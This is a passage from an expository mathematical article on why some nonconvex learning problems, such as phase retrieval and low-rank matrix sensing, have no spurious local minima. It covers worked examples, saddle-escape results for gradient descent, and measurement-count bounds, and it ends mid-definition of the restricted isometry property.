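# Nonconvex learning problems without spurious local minima, and the failed conjecture for ReLU networks

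## Local minima, saddle points and what the theorems claim

Training a machine-learning model usually means choosing numbers, called parameters, that minimize a measure of error, called the loss. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph), a method that keeps moving downhill moves toward the lowest value. Most losses of interest are nonconvex, and a downhill path can end at a much higher value. Between about 2015 and 2017, researchers proved that several nonconvex learning problems have no such bad stopping places, provided the data meet certain assumptions. These problems include phase retrieval (recovering a signal from measurements that have lost its phase), matrix completion (filling in a matrix from some of its entries), tensor decomposition and dictionary learning. Many hoped that the same would hold for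 small neural networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which turn an input z into max(0, z). In December 2017, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir showed that it does not. The proofs and the refutation both concern the loss landscape, which is the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters, and in particular where its minima, maxima and saddle points lie.

The loss at a parameter vector x with d entries is f(x). The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of first derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeats the update x ← x − η∇f(x), where η is the step size. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. The curvature of f along a unit vector v is vᵀ∇²f(x)v, and the lowest curvature over all directions is the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min.

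A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, and it is the only kind of point where gradient descent can stop. A global minimum has a loss no higher than that of any other point. A local minimum has a loss no higher than that of any point in some small neighbourhood, so a point in the middle of a perfectly flat plateau counts as one. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than that of a global minimum. A saddle point is a critical point with points of both higher and lower loss arbitrarily close to it.

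The Hessian often determines which of these a critical point is. If every eigenvalue is positive, the point is a local minimum. If some eigenvalue is negative, the loss decreases along the corresponding eigenvector, and the point is called a strict saddle. This definition also covers local maxima with negative curvature, as *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) states explicitly. Grouping them together is harmless because anyone minimising a loss wants to avoid both. When λ_min is zero, the Hessian alone can't determine the type of point. For example, x⁴ and x³ both have zero slope and zero curvature at 0, but x⁴ has a minimum there and x³ has a saddle.

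A second-order critical point is a point with zero gradient and no direction of negative curvature. A landscape is benign if every second-order critical point is a global minimum. This is stronger than having no spurious local minima, because it also excludes non-strict saddles, which have no direction of negative curvature. For example, x³ has no local minima, but *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) points out that gradient descent on it with a step size of at most 1/3 converges to the saddle at 0 from an interval of starting points to its right. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) notes that non-strict saddles can also occur in linear networks (networks without any nonlinear unit) with three or more layers. The loss ½(ab − 1)² of a two-layer network with weights a and b has a strict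 saddle at the origin, with curvatures 1 and −1. With a third weight c, the loss becomes ½(abc − 1)², whose Hessian at the origin is zero, so the origin is still a saddle but not a strict one.

In a learning problem, let φ(x, z) be the loss of parameters x on a data point z. The population loss is the expectation of φ(x, z) over the data distribution, and the empirical loss is its average over a finite sample. An algorithm normally has only the sample, but proofs tend to be easier for the population loss. Extending a result from one loss to the other requires a separate argument.

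### A worked example

Let M = diag(3, 1), the 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and look for the vector x = (x₁, x₂) whose outer product xxᵀ comes closest to it. With the squared norm of a matrix meaning the sum of its squared entries, the loss is

f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖² = ¼[(x₁² − 3)² + 2x₁²x₂² + (x₂² − 1)²].

Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, use the general version of this problem as a warm-up for harder ones. Differentiating once and twice gives

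∇f(x) = (‖x‖²I − M)x, with components (‖x‖² − 3)x₁ and (‖x‖² − 1)x₂,

∇²f(x) = ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M.

At a critical point, both components of the gradient are zero. The coordinates x₁ and x₂ cannot both be nonzero, because ‖x‖² would then equal both 3 and 1. If x₂ = 0, then x₁ is 0 or ±√3, and if x₁ = 0, then x₂ is 0 or ±1, so there are five critical points.

| Critical point | Loss | Hessian | Type |
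|---|---|---|---|
| (±√3, 0) | 0.25 | diag(6, 2) | global minimum |
| (0, ±1) | 2.25 | diag(−2, 2) | strict saddle |
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | diag(−3, −1) | local maximum |

The loss grows without bound far from the origin, so a global minimum exists and must be one of the five critical points. The lowest value, 0.25, occurs at (±√3, 0). It is not zero because xxᵀ has rank one and M has rank two. The other three points all have a direction of negative curvature, so the landscape is benign. The loss is not convex, because the origin lies halfway between the two minima and has ten times their loss.

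Gradient descent multiplies x₁ by 1 + η(3 − ‖x‖²) at each step. If x₁ starts at 0, it stays there, so the iterates remain on the vertical axis and converge to one of the saddles unless they start at the origin. Near (0, 1) the squared norm is about 1, so with η = 0.1 a nonzero x₁ grows by about 20 per cent a step. At that rate it goes from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 34 steps. Starting a thousand times closer to the axis adds only about 38 steps. Descent then converges to (√3, 0) if x₁ is positive and to (−√3, 0) if it is negative.

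Convergence is fast close to a minimum. A bound proved by Chi and colleagues implies that gradient descent with step size 1/13.5, started within about 0.077 of (√3, 0), reduces its distance to the minimum by at least one twenty-seventh (about 3.7 per cent) at every step. This bound is conservative. The curvatures at the minimum are 6 and 2, so each step removes about 15 per cent of the error in the slower direction.

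The same pattern holds in any dimension. For a positive semidefinite M (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalue) whose eigenvalues are λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ with unit eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ, the critical points are the origin and the points ±√λₖ uₖ. At ±√λₖ uₖ the curvature along u₁ is λₖ − λ₁, which is negative for every k > 1. Moving along u₁ from any of these points therefore leads downhill, towards one of the global minima ±√λ₁ u₁.

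### From the landscape to an algorithm

Each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope at the current point, which is zero at both spurious and global minima. Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020), in *From Symmetry to Geometry*, name two geometric obstructions to nonconvex optimisation: spurious local minima, which trap descent, and saddles so flat that no efficient method can find a descent direction. Because of such flat regions, finding even a local minimum is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every function. A benign landscape has neither obstruction. One must still prove that some simple method reliably reaches second-order critical points, but that proof need not be repeated for each learning problem.

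Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, supplied an early version, which they then applied to tensor decomposition. They call a twice-differentiable function strict saddle if its Hessian is positive definite at every local minimum and has a negative eigenvalue at every other critical point. An algorithm never lands exactly on a critical point, so they also needed a version with margins. A function is (α, γ, ε, δ)-strict saddle if every point x satisfies at least one of these conditions:

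- the gradient is large, ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ ε;
- the curvature is clearly negative in some direction, λ_min ≤ −γ;
- x lies within δ of a local minimum, and within 2δ of that minimum all curvatures are at least α.

Their algorithm runs gradient descent on noisy gradients and adds a random unit vector to the gradient at each step. Where the gradient is large, the ordinary step lowers the loss. Near a minimum, the iterates stay nearby with high probability. Near a saddle, the noise gives the iterate a small component along the downhill direction, and the following gradient steps amplify it, as x₁ grew in the example. For bounded functions with Lipschitz gradients and Hessians (ones that change by at most a constant times the distance moved), the method comes close to some local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension and the other parameters. The theorem does not establish whether that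 minimum is global, which depends on the loss landscape.

The noise is not necessary for eventual convergence. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, the step size is constant and below 1/L, and the starting point is drawn from any distribution with a density, then gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle.

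The proof generalises what happened on the vertical axis. Near a strict saddle, the points from which descent converges to it lie on a surface whose dimension is the number of non-negative Hessian eigenvalues. That number is smaller than d, so the surface has zero volume. Any run that converges to the saddle must reach this surface after finitely many steps. With a step size below 1/L, the update map is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the set of points that land on the surface after k steps also has zero volume. The union of these sets over all k therefore has zero volume too.

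Some of the theorem's conditions have turned out to be unnecessary. The original argument covered countably many saddles. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended it to saddles that are not isolated, and to some functions without a global Lipschitz constant. The example above has no such constant, since its curvature grows with ‖x‖². More recently, Musat and Boumal removed the Lipschitz assumption altogether for almost every constant step size. They also gave the first such guarantee for a slightly modified version of a standard line search, which picks each step size by trial.

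Convergence, however, remains an assumption, and it can fail on a benign landscape. Josz, Ouyang and colleagues (2018), in *A theory on the absence of spurious solutions*, give the function (x² + x⁴)/(1 + x⁴). Its only local minimum is the global one at 0, where the value is 0. From x = −3, where the value is about 1.10, a path to 0 must cross a hump about 1.21 high near x = −1.55. Descent with small steps instead moves towards minus infinity, and the loss falls towards 1. This escape to infinity cannot happen when the loss grows without bound in every direction.

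### Speed

Lee and colleagues' theorem puts no limit on the number of steps. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit that hardly depends on the dimension for gradient descent with occasional noise. The algorithm, perturbed gradient descent, takes ordinary steps until the gradient is small, then moves the iterate to a random point in a small ball around it. It makes no further random move for a set number of steps. If the loss has not dropped enough by then, the algorithm stops and returns the point from before the move.

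The target is an ε-second-order critical point, where ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min ≥ −√(ρε). Here ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, and ℓ below is that of the gradient. With f* the lowest value of f, the algorithm gets there with high probability in about

ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²

steps, times a factor that grows as the fourth power of the logarithm of d and the other parameters. Without that factor, the expression is the classical bound for gradient descent to reach a point where merely the gradient is small. The noise method of Ge and colleagues needed a number of steps growing at least as d⁴. The improvement comes from a closer look at the starts from which descent stays stuck near a saddle. In the random ball they form a thin, warped pancake. Of two points separated along the most downhill direction by more than a small fraction of the ball's radius, at least one escapes, so the pancake has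 little volume and a random move seldom lands in it.

For low-rank matrix factorisation, a close relative of the worked example, Jin and colleagues obtained a bound that holds even from x₀ = 0, where plain gradient descent would never move. The number of steps goes up when each gradient comes from random data. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives about ε⁻⁴ steps, with an extra factor of d if the individual random gradients are not Lipschitz. All these rates also contain the constants ℓ and ρ. Chi and colleagues caution that these often grow with the size of the problem, so "nearly dimension-free" can understate the number of steps needed.

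Plain gradient descent has no comparable guarantee. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of d variables on which descent from a uniformly random point of the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ stays far from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. Perturbed gradient descent needs only polynomially many. On this function, descent passes d saddles in turn, and each delay lengthens the next. The function x₁² − x₂² shows why. With step size ¼, each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5, so x₁ shrinks while x₂ grows. If descent must leave the next saddle along x₁, it arrives there much closer to the set of points from which it would never escape, and each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor. Adding fresh noise at every saddle stops the delays from accumulating. *A Realistic Example in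 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) reports that two variables are enough for exponential delay on some functions.

These functions show that a theorem about minima does not by itself bound the running time. Getting a bound requires either added noise or an analysis of the particular problem. The functions were constructed to be slow, so they do not show that plain descent is slow on phase retrieval or matrix completion.

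### Spurious minima that descent misses

A benign landscape is sufficient but not necessary for descent to succeed. A spurious minimum matters only if descent from a typical starting point ends there, which depends on the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which descent reaches it.

In *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019) studied the recovery of a hidden vector from a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor (an array with three or more indices) that both contain it. In one setting, they used a three-index tensor at a fixed noise level and varied the strength of the matrix signal. At strength 2.7 the landscape has no spurious minima. At 2.3 it has exponentially many, but gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, still finds the good minimum from a random start. Their formula predicts that gradient flow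 fails below 2.0, and at 1.9 it no longer finds the signal. The spurious minima that trap gradient flow from a random start are the numerous shallow ones with high loss. As the signal grows, these become saddles that slope towards the hidden vector, well before the deeper spurious minima disappear. A random start almost never lands in the basins of the deeper minima. The formula rests on arguments from statistical physics and is not a theorem, but it agrees closely with numerical estimates.

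Spurious minima can also have large basins. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) starts from a matrix-completion instance with 2^⌈n/2⌉ equally good global minima. Gradient flow from a rotationally symmetric random start reaches each of them with equal probability. A tiny change to the instance leaves one correct answer, unique up to sign, and makes the other minima spurious, with basins almost as large as before. Gradient flow then reaches the correct answer with probability at most of order 2^−⌈n/2⌉.

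A small ReLU network falls between these cases. In *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a network that applies one shared weight vector to separate patches of a Gaussian input, using labels from a fixed network of the same form. They proved that the loss has a spurious local minimum. From a random start, a version of gradient descent that treats the length and direction of the weight vector separately can recover the true weights or end in the spurious minimum, each with a probability bounded away from zero. Several random restarts make success almost certain.

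## Phase retrieval

Optical detectors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase, which is the position of the wave within its cycle. Phase retrieval means recovering a signal from intensities alone, a task that arises in crystallography, microscopy and astronomy. The unknown signal is a vector x* with n entries (this section writes n for the dimension). Known measurement vectors a₁, …, aₘ yield m numbers

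yᵢ = |aᵢᵀx*|².

When the signal and measurement vectors are real, the only missing information is the sign of each aᵢᵀx*. Since x* and −x* give identical data, x* can be recovered only up to sign. For complex signals, the solutions are determined only up to a common phase factor and form a circle.

The usual least-squares loss, in the real case, is

f(x) = (1/4m) Σᵢ [(aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ]².

This is a degree-four polynomial in x and also the squared loss of a single neuron that squares its input. Like the loss in the earlier worked example, it is nonconvex because the origin lies between two equally good minima, here x* and −x*.

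### The population loss

Suppose the entries of each measurement vector a are independent standard Gaussian variables. Then the average of (aᵀx)⁴ is 3‖x‖⁴, and the average of (aᵀx)²(aᵀx*)² is ‖x‖²‖x*‖² + 2(xᵀx*)². Expanding the square in f and inserting these averages gives the population loss

F(x) = ¾‖x‖⁴ + ¾‖x*‖⁴ − ½‖x‖²‖x*‖² − (xᵀx*)².

An equivalent form is ½‖xxᵀ − x*(x*)ᵀ‖² + ¼(‖x‖² − ‖x*‖²)². The first term is twice the loss of the earlier worked example, with M = x*(x*)ᵀ, and the second penalises any difference in length between x and x*.

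The derivatives, which Liu, Wang and Wu (2024), in *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples*, write out for a signal of length one, are

∇F(x) = (3‖x‖² − ‖x*‖²)x − 2(xᵀx*)x*,

∇²F(x) = 6xxᵀ + (3‖x‖² − ‖x*‖²)I − 2x*(x*)ᵀ.

At a critical point, (3‖x‖² − ‖x*‖²)x = 2(xᵀx*)x*. If x is orthogonal to x*, the right side is zero, so either x = 0 or ‖x‖² = ‖x*‖²/3. If x is not orthogonal to x*, the right side is a nonzero multiple of x*, so x = cx* for some nonzero number c. Substituting this gives 3c² − 1 = 2, so c = ±1. These are the only critical points, and their properties for ‖x*‖ = 1 are as follows.

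| Critical point | Loss | Curvature along x* | Other curvatures | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±x* | 0 | 6 | 2 | global minimum |
| x orthogonal to x*, ‖x‖² = 1/3 | 2/3 | −2 | 2 along x, 0 in the rest | strict saddle |
| 0 | 3/4 | −3 | −1 | local maximum |

The saddles form a sphere on which the loss is constant, so n − 2 of the curvatures at each saddle are zero. The curvature along x* is negative, so each saddle is still strict, and the population landscape is therefore benign.

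The curvature of −2 also gives an estimate of how long descent stays near the saddles. A random starting point of length one has a component of only about 1/√n along x*. Near the saddles, gradient flow makes this component grow like e²ᵗ, so it reaches a constant size at time t of about ¼ log n. Plain gradient descent on the empirical loss behaves similarly if there are enough measurements. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Chen and colleagues that, given on the order of n log¹³ n measurements, descent from a random start comes within ε of the solution in on the order of log n + log(1/ε) steps. Descent therefore avoids the exponential delays that are possible on artificial functions.

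### From infinitely many measurements to finitely many

Sun, Qu and Wright (2016), in *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval*, started from an experiment with n = 100 and m = 5n log n measurements. They ran gradient descent from 100 random starting points, and every run found a global minimum. Their main theorem explains this for complex Gaussian measurements. There are constants C and c such that, if m ≥ Cn log³ n, then with probability at least 1 − c/m the empirical loss has no spurious local minima and has negative curvature in some direction at every saddle. The only minima are x* and its copies with a different common phase. (In the complex case the saddles of the population loss have squared length ‖x*‖²/2 instead of ‖x*‖²/3.)

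Proving this by showing that the gradient and Hessian of f are close to their population values everywhere would take on the order of n² measurements, because f contains fourth powers of Gaussian variables, which are occasionally very large. If x is the unit vector in the direction of a₁, then (a₁ᵀx)⁴ = ‖a₁‖⁴, which is about n², so this single measurement adds about n²/(4m) to the loss. When m is of order n log n, that contribution is of order n/log n, while the population loss at x stays bounded. McRae (2026), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, uses the same example to show that phase retrieval lacks the restricted isometry property, the main tool for matrix sensing, unless m is at least of order n².

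The proof works with far fewer measurements because these errors go mostly in one direction. An average of non-negative terms can be far above its expectation when one term is huge, but it is rarely far below. Sun and colleagues therefore arranged the argument so that it needs only lower bounds on such averages. They divided the space into three regions:

- Where the population loss has clearly negative curvature towards the nearest copy of x*, the empirical loss does too. This region contains the origin and the saddles.
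- Within ‖x*‖/√7 of a solution, the empirical loss is strongly convex along the line to the nearest solution, so the solutions are the only critical points there.
- Everywhere else, the gradient is at least ‖x*‖²‖x‖/1000 in size, so there are no critical points.

The last region is the hardest. The loss decreases in one part as x shrinks, and in the other as x moves straight towards the nearest solution. The terms that measure the slope towards the solution can have either sign, so the lower-bound argument does not apply directly. Sun and colleagues replaced the slope with a smaller quantity made of bounded terms. Only this step requires n log³ n measurements, while n log n are enough for the others.

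The theorem assumes independent Gaussian measurement vectors and noiseless data. It also assumes that x* is fixed before the vectors are drawn, so it does not guarantee that a single set of vectors works for every signal. In optics, the measurements are usually Fourier intensities. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval* that recovering a discrete signal from the magnitudes of its Fourier transform is NP-complete in general. An efficient method for arbitrary measurement vectors is therefore unlikely to exist, and the theorem depends on the randomness of the measurements.

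### How many measurements are necessary?

In the real case, 2n − 1 generic measurements determine x* up to sign, so the smallest possible number of measurements is of order n. Sun and colleagues conjectured from numerical experiments that n log n measurements, or even a constant multiple of n, would make the quartic loss benign. Cai, Huang and colleagues proved the n log n version for real signals.

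They improved the bound by examining the curvature only at critical points. Take ‖x*‖ = 1, let u = x/‖x‖, and let σ be the cosine of the angle between x and x*. Write A, B and D for the averages over the measurements of (aᵀu)⁴, (aᵀu)²(aᵀx*)² and (aᵀx*)⁴. At a nonzero critical point the slope along x is zero, which forces ‖x‖² = B/A. The curvature along x* is then

3‖x‖²B − D = (3B² − AD)/A.

The population values are A = D = 3 and B = 1 + 2σ², so the curvature is negative when 1 + 2σ² < √3, or |σ| is below about 0.605. The troublesome fourth powers are in A, and they help here because a larger A makes 3B² − AD more negative. A separate argument excludes critical points with |σ| ≥ 0.5 outside a small ball around each solution. The two regions overlap and together cover everything except the two balls. A constant multiple of n measurements suffices for both arguments. Only the proof that the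 loss is strongly convex inside the balls requires n log n.

McRae's proof of the same bound shows where the logarithm comes from. It replaces the Gaussian assumption with two conditions that one could in principle check for a given set of measurement vectors. The empirical loss must never fall far below the population loss, in relative terms, and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ must not be much larger than its population value, which is 3 when ‖x*‖ = 1. Among m Gaussian measurements, the largest yᵢ is about 2 log m, and the corresponding ‖aᵢ‖² is about n. That measurement alone makes the largest eigenvalue at least about 2n log m/m, which stays bounded only if m is at least of order n log n.

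A similar effect destroys convexity near the solution. The Hessian of f is the average of [3(aᵢᵀx)² − (aᵢᵀx*)²]aᵢaᵢᵀ. A measurement with large aᵢᵀx* and small aᵢᵀx contributes strongly negative curvature in the direction of aᵢ. Liu and colleagues proved that if m is at least n but grows more slowly than n log n, the lowest curvature tends to minus infinity as n grows at any fixed point near x* that is not on the line through x* and the origin. At a given point, this effect can require an extremely large n to appear, but they also proved that at less extreme dimensions there are points with negative curvature within a distance of order √(log m/n) of x*. In their experiments with m = 5n, convexity within 0.1 of x* failed once n exceeded about 10,000.

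This does not produce a spurious minimum, since a point with negative curvature cannot be a local minimum. It does mean that a proof for fewer than n log n measurements cannot rely on convexity near the solution. Liu and colleagues offered a partial replacement called one-point strong convexity:

∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ c‖x − x*‖²

for some constant c > 0. Under this condition every small step of gradient descent moves closer to x*, even if the loss is not convex. It holds with high probability in a ring around x* whenever m/n tends to infinity, however slowly. The outer radius of the ring is constant and the inner radius tends to zero. Combined with the result of Cai, Huang and colleagues for the rest of the space, this implies that every second-order critical point lies at a vanishing distance from x* or −x*. Any spurious minimum would then be nearly correct. Inside a still smaller ball, with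 a radius of order √(log m/n) up to logarithmic factors, one-point convexity fails as well when m grows more slowly than n log n. Exact recovery therefore needs another argument.

### Evidence for a constant multiple of n

Simulations and calculations from statistical physics suggest that gradient descent does not need the logarithm to succeed. In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) ran gradient flow from random starts with the length of x fixed to that of x*. With n = 16,384, the loss did not fall to zero at m = 6n. At 12n only some runs found the signal, and at 18n and 24n the loss fell to zero quickly.

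Once m/n exceeds a critical ratio, the spurious minima that trap descent turn into saddles that slope towards the signal, as in the noisy matrix and tensor problem that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also studied. They estimated the critical ratio at 13.8 using the replica method, a technique from physics that is not mathematically rigorous. The estimate covers only the minima that trap descent, so rarer spurious minima could still exist above that ratio.

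*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) uses the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of critical points of a random function, to derive an upper bound on the number of local minima. Among points of length one that are orthogonal to the signal, the bound predicts that local minima disappear at about m = 7.5n. At m = 6.5n it still permits exponentially many, but the Hessian at these points has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is correlated with the signal. Simulations of gradient descent with n = 512 agreed closely with the predictions.

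This does not answer the original question, because the derivation is at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics and the loss is not the quartic one. Maillard and colleagues divided each term by yᵢ plus a small constant, so that a few very large measurements could not dominate the sum. Those measurements are the source of the logarithm in the proofs for the quartic loss.

Li, Cai and Wei (2019), in *Towards the optimal construction of a loss function without spurious local minima*, gave a full proof for another modified loss. They multiplied each term of the quartic loss by a factor that equals 1 for ordinary values and falls smoothly to 0 when yᵢ or (aᵢᵀx)² is unusually large. With real Gaussian measurements, taking m to be a constant multiple of n is then enough to exclude spurious minima and give every saddle a direction of negative curvature. Li, Cai and Wei also compared gradient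 descent on the two losses with n = 128 and m between 4n and 10n. The success rates were almost identical with a small step size. With a step three times as large, the modified loss succeeded in more than 80 per cent of cases from m = 6n, while the original hardly ever succeeded even at 10n. Large measurements therefore do cause trouble in practice, but a smaller step avoided it in these tests.

In September 2026, it was still unknown whether the unmodified quartic loss is benign with a constant multiple of n measurements. In June, McRae (2026) cited numerical and heuristic evidence that it is in *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, and judged that a proof would need fundamentally different arguments. In September, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* that the landscape "seems unfavorable"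 at this sample size. Neither view has been proved. Liu and colleagues' result rules out a method of proof, and the simulations show only that descent usually avoids whatever spurious minima exist.

### Searching over wider matrices

Another way to remove the logarithm is to keep the quartic loss and enlarge the set of candidates. In his first 2026 paper, McRae replaced the vector x with an n × p matrix X and (aᵢᵀx)² with ‖Xᵀaᵢ‖². The loss then measures how well XXᵀ reproduces the data. Because x*(x*)ᵀ has rank one, one column is enough to represent the answer, and p > 1 over-parameterises the problem. The extra columns give descent more directions in which to lower the loss. The problem has np unknowns, compared with order n² for PhaseLift, a convex method that searches over all positive semidefinite n × n matrices.

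The benefit can be read off from one of McRae's theorems. Let ‖x*‖ = 1, and let L be an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ, the matrix that caused the logarithm. Suppose that for every n × p matrix X the average squared error in the measurements is at least

α‖XXᵀ − x*(x*)ᵀ‖² + β(‖X‖² − 1)².

Then every second-order critical point satisfies XXᵀ = x*(x*)ᵀ, provided that

(p + 2)(1 + β/(pβ + α))α > 2L.

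For real Gaussian measurements, the population values are α = 2 and β = 1, so the condition simplifies to p + 3 > L. With a single column, the condition holds for any L below 4, and each additional column raises this limit by 1. When m is a constant multiple of n, L grows like log n, so p must too.

This argument would fail if α shrank as p increased, which can happen in general matrix problems. Phase retrieval avoids this because XXᵀ and the measurement matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ are positive semidefinite. McRae split XXᵀ − x*(x*)ᵀ into a low-rank part and a positive semidefinite part. Measurements of the second part are non-negative, so they cannot cancel, and their average stays large however many columns X has. The resulting theorem guarantees recovery from a constant multiple of n measurements with p at most of order log n. It also covers noisy data and the broader class of sub-Gaussian measurements,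 whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

Far fewer columns were enough in experiments. McRae ran 100 random trials with n = 50 at each of several small ratios m/n. With p = 3, every trial recovered the signal exactly, while p = 1 and p = 2 failed on some of the same problems.

McRae's second paper replaces the quartic loss with the amplitude loss, the average of (|aᵢᵀx| − √yᵢ)². This loss grows only quadratically, so large measurements have less influence, and in practice it often requires fewer measurements. It is benign with a constant number of columns and a constant multiple of n sub-Gaussian measurements. However, it is not differentiable wherever some aᵢᵀx is zero. McRae proved nearly the same guarantees for a smooth version that treats the missing phases as additional unknowns. Other researchers had already shown that certain smoothed amplitude losses are benign with a single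 column and a constant multiple of n Gaussian measurements. For the unsmoothed loss, McRae could not tell whether more than one column is necessary or whether only the proof requires it.

Kinks in an empirical loss can create spurious minima that the population loss does not have. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) shows this for a non-smooth form of phase retrieval. In experiments with four-dimensional signals and between 12 and 64 Gaussian measurements, the empirical loss was likely to contain a sharp spurious minimum, meaning that the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from it. Subgradient methods, the counterpart of gradient descent for non-smooth losses, rarely got stuck in these minima.

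All these theorems assume that different measurements are independent, which is unrealistic for most optical instruments. Cai, Jin and colleagues studied a more realistic model called coded diffraction patterns. A random mask multiplies each entry of the signal by a known random number, and a detector records the n Fourier intensities of the result. Measurements made with the same mask depend on one another. The researchers proved that with order log n masks, and therefore order n log n measurements, the quartic loss is benign for noiseless data if X has order log⁵ n columns. They know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for coded diffraction patterns with any number of columns.

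The fifth power follows from McRae's condition because, for these measurements, the proven lower bound on the squared error is weaker by a factor of log⁴ n, and L contributes one more logarithm. The guarantee has little bearing on problems of ordinary size. Even with a constant factor of 1, log⁵(2n) exceeds n until n reaches about 500,000, so below that size the guarantee requires more than n columns, and a matrix with n columns is already no smaller than the one in the convex method.

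## Matrix sensing and matrix completion

Phase retrieval is a special case of a larger problem. The number (aᵢᵀx*)² is a weighted sum of the entries of x*(x*)ᵀ, with the entries of aᵢaᵢᵀ as weights, so the data are linear measurements of an unknown matrix of rank one. In matrix sensing, the unknown is an n × n matrix M* whose rank r is much smaller than n, and the data are

bᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M*⟩ for i = 1, …, m,

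where the Aᵢ are known matrices and ⟨A, M⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. In matrix completion, each measurement reveals one entry of M*. Recommender systems are the usual example: rows stand for users, columns for products, and most of the ratings are missing.

Suppose first that M* is positive semidefinite. Then M* = U*(U*)ᵀ for some n × r matrix U*, and one can search over n × r matrices U for the lowest value of

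f(U) = (1/2m) Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩ − bᵢ)².

Writing the unknown matrix as M = UUᵀ is called the Burer–Monteiro factorisation, after Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro, who proposed it in 2003. It keeps the rank at r or below and uses much less memory. With n = 10,000 and r = 10, U has 100,000 entries, while a symmetric n × n matrix has about 50 million free entries. However, the squared error is convex in M but not in U. As a function of U, it is a polynomial of degree four and is nonconvex for the same reason as in phase retrieval.

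The data cannot determine U* itself. If R is an r × r orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), then RRᵀ = I and (UR)(UR)ᵀ = UUᵀ, so U and UR have the same loss. For r = 1, R can only be ±1, which gives the sign ambiguity of phase retrieval. For r ≥ 2, the solutions form a continuous curved set, so a matrix U can satisfy UUᵀ = U*U*ᵀ exactly and still be far from U*.

### The alignment argument

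Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, deal with this ambiguity by comparing U with the nearest solution. They choose the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖U − U*R‖ and define

Δ = U − U*R.

The proof then shows that the loss curves downwards along Δ at every critical point other than a global minimum. It needs only this direction and does not require finding the critical points.

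The argument is simplest when every entry of M* is known, so that the loss is ½‖UUᵀ − M*‖². Let E = UUᵀ − M* be the error. Multiplying out the products confirms that

UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ = E + ΔΔᵀ.

If U moves to U + tΔ, the error therefore becomes E + t(E + ΔΔᵀ) + t²ΔΔᵀ. Differentiating the loss with respect to t at t = 0 gives

- first derivative: ⟨E, E + ΔΔᵀ⟩,
- second derivative: ‖E + ΔΔᵀ‖² + 2⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩.

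At a critical point the first derivative is zero, so ⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ = −‖E‖². Substituting this into the second derivative leaves

‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3‖E‖².

The last step is the inequality ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≤ 2‖E‖², which depends on the alignment. The best R makes UᵀU*R symmetric and positive semidefinite, so ‖E‖² equals ½‖ΔΔᵀ‖² plus two nonnegative terms. Without alignment the inequality can fail. For example, at U = −U*, E is zero but U − U* is −2U*. The inequality implies that the second derivative is at most −‖E‖², which is negative unless UUᵀ = M*, so the landscape is benign.

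With two columns, U can now represent the matrix diag(3, 1) from the earlier rank-one example exactly, for instance as U* = diag(√3, 1). One critical point is U = diag(√3, 0), which contains the first eigenvector but not the second. Here Δ = diag(0, −1), so moving along Δ in either direction adds the missing eigenvector. The error is E = diag(0, −1) and ΔΔᵀ = diag(0, 1), so the second derivative along Δ is 1 − 3 = −2.

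### Sensing with nearly isometric measurements

With fewer measurements than entries, the loss replaces ‖E‖² by the average of ⟨Aᵢ, E⟩². The calculation still works if this average is close to ‖E‖² for the matrices that occur in it. The restricted isometry property, or RIP, states this requirement. The measurements satisfy it at rank k with constant δ < 1 if

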